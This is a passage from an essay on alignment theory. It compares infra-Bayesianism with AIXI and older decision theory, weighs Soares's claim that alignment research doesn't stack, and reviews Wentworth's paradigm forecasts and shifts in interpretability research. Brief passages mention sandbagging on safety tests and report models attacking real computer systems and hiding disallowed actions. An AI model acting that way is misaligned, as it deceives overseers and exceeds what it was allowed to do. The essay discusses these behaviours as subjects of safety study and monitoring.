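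A Bayesian who put the probability at 0.35 would also decline the bet. The theories differ when someone also offers the opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event doesn't occur. Its worst expected value is also 0.3, so the infra-Bayesian agent prefers the sure 0.4 to either bet. No Bayesian can do that, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more.

However, the agent would accept a coin toss between the two bets, because that pays 1 with probability one half whatever the event's probability. The agent therefore values the two bets equally but prefers a mixture of them to either one, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition on mixtures.

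### What economists and statisticians already had

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this way of choosing in 1989. They required the condition on mixtures to hold only when an agent mixes its options with a sure payoff, and added that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. They proved that an agent satisfying their axioms chooses by the worst expected value over a closed convex set of distributions. The theory accounts for many people's preference for betting on an urn in which half the balls are red over one with an unknown mixture of colours. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) also uses this preference as motivation.

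The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* also represents beliefs by sets of distributions but doesn't require worst-case choice. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the betting interpretation behind this tradition, in which an agent has separate buying and selling prices. In the example, the agent would pay up to 0.3 for the bet and sell it for no less than 0.7. At a price of 0.4, Walley's agent may have no preference, much like Thornley's agent choosing between lives of different lengths.

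For one-off choices, the charge that infra-Bayesianism renames existing ideas is correct. It represents beliefs as Walley did, and its agents choose as Gilboa and Schmeidler's do. Kosoy said so on the AXRP podcast, adding that she had read little about imprecise probability when she first had the idea. Any originality must be in what she and Appel added to the earlier work.

### Remembering what was at stake

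One addition concerns updating. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1 point. Otherwise the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red or black, getting 1 point for a correct bet.

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black. It then wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, so its expected score is 2/3. If it planned to bet on red and there were no yellow balls, it would win on only 30 balls.

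Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution in its set separately, the bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case, where there are no black balls, while red has a probability of at least 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red, against its own plan.

Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching an offset to each distribution, which records what the agent would have expected to gain from the outcomes that didn't happen. They also keep the original probabilities of red and black during the comparison:

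| | No black balls | 60 black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset for yellow | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Bet on black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent now keeps to its plan. The idea has a precedent in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 proposal that an agent could update by fixing what it would have received if the event hadn't occurred. Kosoy and Appel store that information in the hypothesis itself, so the agent can keep updating without going back to its original beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the offset as one reason the theory is more than a direct application of sets of distributions.

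### Translating between types of hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses come in several types, and some differ only in notation. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces "infradistributions", which suit an agent that maximizes its worst-case utility, with "ultradistributions", which suit one that minimizes its worst-case loss. If loss is 1 minus the payoff, the sure payoff of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 and the bet has a worst-case loss of 0.7, so the agent still chooses the sure payoff. Kosoy and Appel call the change purely notational, and Appel found it fairly easy to convert proofs from one form to the other.

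Offsets can't always be translated away. Suppose yellow is worth half a point, and the agent has learned that the ball isn't yellow. It compares three bets that pay 1 on red and 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively on black. With offsets, their worst-case values are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3.

No plain set of distributions over red and black ranks the bets this way. The bet paying ½ on black could be as good as the bet paying 1 on both colours only if every distribution in the set gave black a probability of 0. But then the bet paying nothing on black would be just as good, and it isn't. Hypotheses with offsets can therefore express preferences that plain sets can't.

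### Learning against an opponent

Kosoy and Appel also added guarantees about learning by trial and error. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), an agent acts repeatedly, and an opponent who knows the history picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best worst-case value under that hypothesis.

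If the agent chooses 1,000 times between the bet and a sure 0.4, the benchmark is 400 points. Even if the event's actual probability is 0.7, so that betting every time would earn about 700, an agent that collects 400 has no regret. If the agent also considers the narrower hypothesis that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7, which is also true in this case, the benchmark rises to 600.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this is an easier standard than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which some related theories require. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason for using the easier standard, because in some of these environments regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

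They prove a regret bound for finite environments where an opponent partly controls the transitions. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the previous one grew with its two-thirds power. Playing 1,000 times as many episodes therefore cuts the bound on average regret by a factor of about 32, compared with 10 before. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so the result is mainly about how much experience an agent needs.

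### Putting the agent inside its world

Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in 2021 that their original theory shared AIXI's division between agent and environment. They gave the example of a towel thrown over a robot's camera to show one problem this causes. The camera going black is easy to describe in terms of the robot's observations. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever that happens is therefore only slightly more complex than one in which they don't, and an agent like AIXI would take it seriously.

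In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations. A construction called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world carries out. The agent then locates itself by finding where its own program runs, and on which inputs. This precisely defines what it means for an agent to be inside the world. *Embedded Agency* describes the need for such a definition but doesn't supply one. But by 2021 Kosoy and Appel had proved only basic mathematical properties of the theory, and none of the improved learning guarantees they hoped for.

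### Where AIXI and infra-Bayesianism meet

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Researchers often treat the missing part as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as complete ignorance about what happens next, which turns the hypothesis into a set of distributions. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst-case value over this set equals AIXI's standard value, because dying is worth the same as receiving zero reward forever.

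The two interpretations can recommend different actions if rewards can't fall that low. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky one has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end means death. If the end means ignorance, and every reward is at least 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3 in the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Appel and Kosoy's guarantees are one reason for pessimism, but only for someone who wants protection against an opponent.

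Wyeth's essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026) places AIXI halfway between the abstract theory associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ordinary machine learning. It compares theories by how much access to an agent's internals they assume. Researchers who use causal diagrams are tempted to assume they know the agent's model of the world, while those who study natural latents start with little access and try to gain more. AIXI theory assumes researchers can specify a goal for an agent whose predictive model they can't read. On this view, the research programs could complement one another.

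Wyeth also thinks that objections from embedded agency are less important than they once seemed, because developers train today's models to predict text and then train them on rewards, and AI improves itself mostly by speeding up software engineering. A commenter replied that AIXI doesn't capture inner alignment, the problem of whether training produces the intended goal, because theorists write in AIXI's goal. Wyeth answered that AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise and could hold a persistent false belief about this. From outside, that would look similar to an inner alignment failure, but an agent that is wrong about its rewards still pursues them, and a trained system may not, so the commenter's objection stands for now.

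In July 2026 Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization devoted to this approach. In the announcement, Wyeth provisionally takes a more modest position, that AIXI is the simplest model that captures the problems of aligning a superintelligence. The announcement lists as an open question how to model embedded agents that improve themselves.

The *Proceedings of ILIAD*, launched to connect alignment theory with academic research, published nine workshop papers in its first issue in 2025. Its organizers report that some academics accuse alignment researchers of reinventing existing ideas and neglecting earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organizers see substantial truth in many of these criticisms. Early work on infra-Bayesianism largely fit the academics' description, but Appel and Kosoy's 2025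 paper appeared at an established learning theory conference and compares its results with earlier bounds.

### Conflicts and separate questions

| Theory | What must be true of its hypotheses | Choice rule | Agent separate from its world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | One describes the world fully | Expected value | Yes |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | One describes the world fully, including similar agents | Expected value | Yes, but no harder to compute than its world |
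| Infra-Bayesianism | One describes a true pattern | Worst case | Yes |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | One describes a true pattern | Worst case | No |

The choice rules conflict, since one can accept a bet that the other rejects on the same evidence. Which rule is better depends on whether designers want a high average or a guaranteed minimum. The theories also conflict over whether a hypothesis has to describe the world fully. Infra-Bayesianism has the stronger case here, at least as a theory of real systems, because an agent much smaller than its world can't meet AIXI's requirement of a full description.

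Other differences arise because the theories address separate questions. Reflective oracles show what unlimited reasoners could consistently believe about one another, while regret bounds show how quickly an agent can learn. Neither addresses how an agent could trust a smarter successor.

### Applying the six tests to ideal agents

Infra-Bayesianism generalizes Bayesian decision theory. When each set contains a single distribution, the worst-case expected value is the ordinary expected value, so the agent maximizes it as a Bayesian would. The theory also covers choices where the agent has no single probability to use, and no Bayesian can reproduce its refusal of both bets. It passes the exclusion test because it rules out some behavior, since a worst-case chooser can never value a coin toss between two options below both of them. The theory recovers earlier results on learning less completely.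 Appel and Kosoy's framework includes ordinary models with one distribution per action, but their lower bound on regret is weaker than the one already known for those models.

Infra-Bayesianism's basic choice rule fails the tests of reach and asymmetry when compared with the work of Gilboa, Schmeidler and Walley. Its hypotheses with offsets pass the asymmetry test when compared with plain sets, and its regret bounds pass the reach test. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can describe an agent's place in the world, which the older theories weren't built to do, but it hasn't yet produced comparable guarantees.

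AIXI with a reflective oracle is the clearest generalization of AIXI. It keeps the computable environments and adds agents like itself, which AIXI's original hypotheses can't express. For known repeated games, it rules out play that never approaches an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected earlier work, finding that a 2016 version of their result hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

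*Embedded Agency* proposes no theory, so it can't pass the tests of recovery or exclusion, but it does well on the test of use. Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism partly as a way to understand embedded agents, and Wyeth and Hutter proved some of the complaints about AIXI as theorems. Infra-Bayesianism has also had some use, in 2026 follow-up papers on reinforcement learning agents and on which of these learning problems a computer can solve efficiently.

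## Whether alignment researchers build on each other's work

Different people developed AIXI and infra-Bayesianism, using different vocabularies, and Wyeth and Hutter connected the two only years later. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, argued in 2023 that such separation is normal in alignment research and that adding researchers therefore does little to bring a solution closer.

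### Four times the researchers

Researchers "stack", in Soares's sense, if a team four times as large can finish in about a quarter of the time. He argues that alignment researchers don't:

- Newcomers who are able to lead research start new directions instead of joining existing ones.
- The directions don't combine, so progress in one does little to speed up the others.
- More leaders therefore mean more directions, but not an earlier solution.

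Soares's evidence is mostly personal observation. He names five leaders (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Kosoy) and sees almost no way that their programs speed each other up. A leader sometimes finds a close collaborator, as Kosoy did in Appel, and Soares guesses that help of all kinds might double a leader's speed. He has also tried and failed to get several leaders to work in one direction. He doesn't think anyone is doing anything wrong, because the range of possible approaches is huge and each leader follows a different intuition. But if every direction takes 30 years, the solution arrives 30 years after the first one began, no matter how many others start later.

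Most large projects could not be finished in a quarter of the time by a team four times as large, because some of their work is sequential. Suppose a project takes one team 10 years, and 5 of those years consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A team four times as large can cut the other 5 years to 1.25, so the project takes 6.25 years, and no team can finish it in under 5. Soares's argument depends on how much of alignment research is sequential, and he gives no estimate.

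Some newcomers do join existing directions. Wyeth took up a theory that Hutter had proposed in 2000, and Nayebi built on a game from Garber's group and a theorem of Carey and Everitt's. Soares could reply that he means a rarer kind of researcher. But if joining an existing direction rules someone out as a visionary, his first premise is true by definition, and no newcomer could be a counterexample.

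Critics of the claim that research directions don't combine compare researchers to crews digging a tunnel from both ends, who can't see each other until they meet. After 2023, researchers partly connected natural latents with condensation, and AIXI with infra-Bayesianism, so Soares may have described the field accurately at the time. But theories with conflicting assumptions, such as Thornley's and Thorstad's, may never connect.

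### Searching in parallel

Having more research directions can bring a solution sooner, even if the directions never combine. Suppose each direction takes 30 years on average to succeed and has the same chance of success every year, however long people have worked on it. With five independent directions, the expected wait for the first success is 30/5 = 6 years, the same as if the work on all five added up perfectly.

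Assuming a constant chance of success over time is too optimistic, because hard problems aren't solved in the first week. If every direction needs 20 years of groundwork and then another 10 years on average, pursuing five in parallel reduces the expected wait for the first success from 30 years to 22, and no number of directions can reduce it below 20. Soares is right that parallel work can't remove a minimum of this kind.

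Parallel search helps most when many research directions fail. If each direction has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41% with five directions and 88% with twenty. These figures assume that the directions fail independently. If all twenty rely on the same false assumption about how future AI systems make decisions, they will probably all fail.

Another reply is that what Soares describes is a habit of the community rather than a feature of the problem. Journal reviewers ask authors how their results relate to earlier ones, but alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums, where a new formalism tends to attract more interest than a literature review. Critics say the community would have understood agents years sooner if it had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on prediction and action.

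This is plausible, and it would be good news, because researchers' habits are easier to change than the mathematics. But even if reviewers require a paper to cite earlier work, the paper may not add a new result. Wang and Huang, for example, cite the economic theory that already implied their main theorem.

### What a paradigm would provide

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" mainly for an achievement that other scientists imitate. Students learn Newton's mechanics by working through solved problems, which also teaches them which questions are worth asking and what counts as an answer. Most research is then "normal science", which applies the paradigm to new cases without questioning its foundations. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early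 eighteenth century. The leading experimenters held many different theories, and Benjamin Franklin's work later gave their successors a common set of problems.

*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) calls alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning roughly that researchers lack the kind of knowledge engineers have when they launch a satellite, such as how to divide the job into parts, which approximations work and what they can ignore. Wentworth thought alignment researchers could make up answers to these questions, but that the answers weren't likely to hold for new kinds of AI system.

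The label "pre-paradigmatic" fits alignment research as a whole better than it fits the parts. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn accepted that the schools of an immature science have paradigms too, but said these don't support steady puzzle-solving. The off-switch game already works as a small paradigm for corrigibility. Garber's group and Agrawal's group each changed one of its assumptions and proved what followed, which resembles the puzzle-solving Kuhn called normal science.

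Some people also doubt that a single paradigm is desirable. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that science benefits from maintaining several systems of practice at once, and that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. The same reasoning applies to alignment, because nobody knows which assumptions will be true of future systems.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, which is that "alignment" covers several goals that may compete. For example, a model that understands its own situation better may make fewer harmful mistakes, but it may also be better at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on safety tests). The paper leaves that question to experimenters. If such goals do compete, researchers can't expect one standard of success to serve them all. However, neither argument justifies having two names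 for the same theorem, since that adds no real variety.

### A forecast that came due in December 2026

Wentworth predicted in December 2021 that alignment would become "basically-paradigmatic" in about five years, with a general roadmap and a set of tools. He expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, but was less sure that anyone else would adopt it. One way to reach a paradigm was to develop a method for extracting all the natural abstractions from a simulated world or a trained network. He compared this method to the thermometer, which let physicists measure heat before they understood it.

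A year later, *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reported that the paradigm's general shape was becoming visible. Christiano, Scott Garrabrant and Wentworth had all come to work on roughly the same problem of matching an AI system's internal concepts with things in the world that people have concepts for, sometimes called ontology identification. Wentworth thought researchers who study the insides of neural networks were approaching it too, from the experimental side. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

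Wentworth's claim about Garrabrant's work was weaker evidence than it seemed, because outsiders could hardly check it. When a reader asked which work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic yet. Agreement on a problem also isn't enough to give researchers a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, which requires a solution that others can copy.

By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon become paradigmatic, and planned to do more of the work himself. He and Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor whose controls would match human concepts, for example by letting a user move one person's head. The editor worked poorly, and they learned little from it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold, but describes the search for the next one as "wide open". The theory can identify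 which quantities to track in a gas, but it explains much less about which laws connect them or how a mind should represent them.

The forecasts did as follows:

| Forecast | Deadline | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions | Mid-2022 | No |
| Field works mainly on decoding neural networks (40%) | End of 2024 | No |
| Field has a general roadmap and tools | About December 2026 | No |
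| Wentworth has a workable paradigm | About December 2026 | Partly |

Wentworth reported that the algorithms for simulated environments didn't arrive. The evidence on the 40% guess comes from the Shallow Review, which first divides the 2025 field into "black-box" and "white-box" work. Only white-box researchers look inside the network. The five-year forecast was central to Wentworth's optimism, and it failed for the field as a whole, though a 40% forecast isn't a bad one just because the event didn't happen. The fallback forecast deserves partial credit because of the theorems about natural latents, but a workable paradigm should also give researchers a good idea of what to do next.

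### Laboratories lower their ambitions

Wentworth expected experimenters to complement the theorists' work by finding out what networks represent. Two of the largest teams that might have done this have since changed their research direction.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had already announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress.

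Most of the reasons in Lindsey's post are about urgency. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less of what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. A team can respond to these pressures without deciding that full explanation is impossible. But the team has also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

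That success counts against Wentworth's 2022 claim that interpreting a network as text without any mathematical structure was "approximately-useless", since the text is clearly useful for catching misbehaviour. The claim could still be true of the more ambitious goal of proving that an AI's concept matches a human one, which no text summary can do. The shift therefore weakens the forecast of convergence more than it weakens the theory of natural latents. It also leaves fewer experimenters likely to test the theory, although Lindsey's team still studies models at different levels of abstraction.

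Some researchers still aim for full explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress in finding simpler circuits that still describe a network faithfully. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can already do "rapid normal science" on networks' own neurons. Cammarata, like many researchers, once believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and that these must be untangled first, but now thinks they misread the standard examples. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron directions examined had one main function, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

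Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, theorists will have much better data about which concepts networks learn. But experienced researchers still disagree about whether the neuron is the right thing to study, so the field looks more like research on electricity before Franklin than like normal science.

### What the counts of papers measure

Publication statistics could in principle show whether alignment researchers build on each other's work, but the existing studies mostly measure co-authorship or the words researchers use.

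Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015 and that most technical questions were still open. Such growth is compatible with either consolidation or fragmentation.

The largest study is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured homophily at 83.1%, meaning that this share of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. How insular this is depends on the communities' relative sizes. If researchers chose collaborators at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within a community if the two were equally large, and 68% would if one had 80% of the researchers. The study also treats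 safety as a single community, so it can't show whether alignment theorists split into schools. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* notes that such data can show that two communities are insular but not that their goals conflict.

*What holds AI safety together?* measures co-authorship within the field, using 200 hand-picked papers. Assortativity in this network was 0.087, on a scale where 0 means that authors mix at random and 1 means that they work only with similar institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular than universities and non-profits. The study leaves out citations, partly because a citation can express either agreement or criticism.

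*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) maps topics in 497 alignment papers, 206 of them purely technical. Annotators found no clear alignment target in 69. The study's automatic analysis clusters abstracts by their words and word pairs. It could easily separate papers that use different names for much the same idea, such as "CIRL" and "assistance games" (the jangle fallacy), and lump together papers that use one term in conflicting ways, such as "outer alignment" (the jingle fallacy). The Shallow Review also tried automatic clustering, and its compilers weren't impressed with the results.

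*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification of results from any of the ten papers it examined. With so few papers, the true rate of verification could be as high as 27.8%, and only one person classified them. Proofs are easier to check than experiments, as Harwood and Gillen showed with the flawed proof about natural latents.

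None of these studies measures how often researchers reuse formal results. Measuring this would require reading the proofs and recording which earlier theorems they use as steps. Krakovna and Kramar's use of the retargetability theorem would count, but a citation given only as motivation, like the one in *RENEW*, wouldn't. Until someone does this, both Soares's claim and the replies to it rest on examples.

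### Theorems their authors don't understand

AI systems can now write theory faster than people can absorb it. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes authors who can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors often can't explain what to try next. STOC received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665, despite a limit of five per author.

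This could fragment alignment theory further. Someone who asked an AI system for a theorem may not notice that it restates an old one, as someone who has worked in the area for years often would. In response, STOC makes submissions public under their authors' names and requires a 20-to-30-minute video that explains, among other things, what is new relative to prior work. An alignment theorist who had to make such a video would need to address the recovery and reach tests.

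The same tools could also reduce fragmentation. STOC expects reviewers to use them to check previous work. A researcher could give an AI system the definitions of two theories and ask it to translate the terms of one into the terms of the other. A proof checker such as Lean could then confirm that each translated axiom follows from the other theory's axioms. If no such translation exists, the system might find a counterexample, like the mopping robot whose flawed world model no reward can reproduce.

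AI systems can already condense mathematics. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the statement being proved stayed the same, whereas translating between theories also requires choosing which statements correspond.

A proof checker can't determine which definitions should be matched. A dictionary between two formalisms could pass every formal check while matching the "off" state in a simple MDP with Carey and Everitt's stricter notion of shutdown. Yet a proof about the "off" state would establish nothing about other agents the robot has created. People would still have to compare what the definitions mean, as they do with Nagel's bridge laws.

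### Doing without universal formalisms

In the essay series *Live Theory* (2024), the alignment researcher Sahil suggests a more radical use of AI. Researchers have traditionally spread an insight by reducing it to definitions that stay the same everywhere, because working out a new theory for each situation would take too long. If AI systems can do that work quickly, people could share the insight informally and have AI produce a formalism for each situation that needs one.

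For example, the idea that an agent should leave its overseers able to correct it might become one set of definitions for a household robot and another for a team of software agents, and nobody would need a definition that covers both. Fragmentation would then matter much less, because the local formalisms would come from a shared idea and people could replace them at will.

This is attractive for designing particular systems, and engineers already adapt their models to the job. It is riskier for safety guarantees, because someone has to check that each new formalism preserves the original idea, and the AI system that wrote it may be one whose reliability is in question. Some results are also valuable because they apply widely. Skalse and colleagues' theorem identifies a problem with nearly every imperfect proxy, and without it designers might have to rediscover that problem for each new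 product. Systems with separate formalisms may also have to work together, and results about groups of agents, like Agrawal and colleagues', require a formalism that describes every agent in the group.
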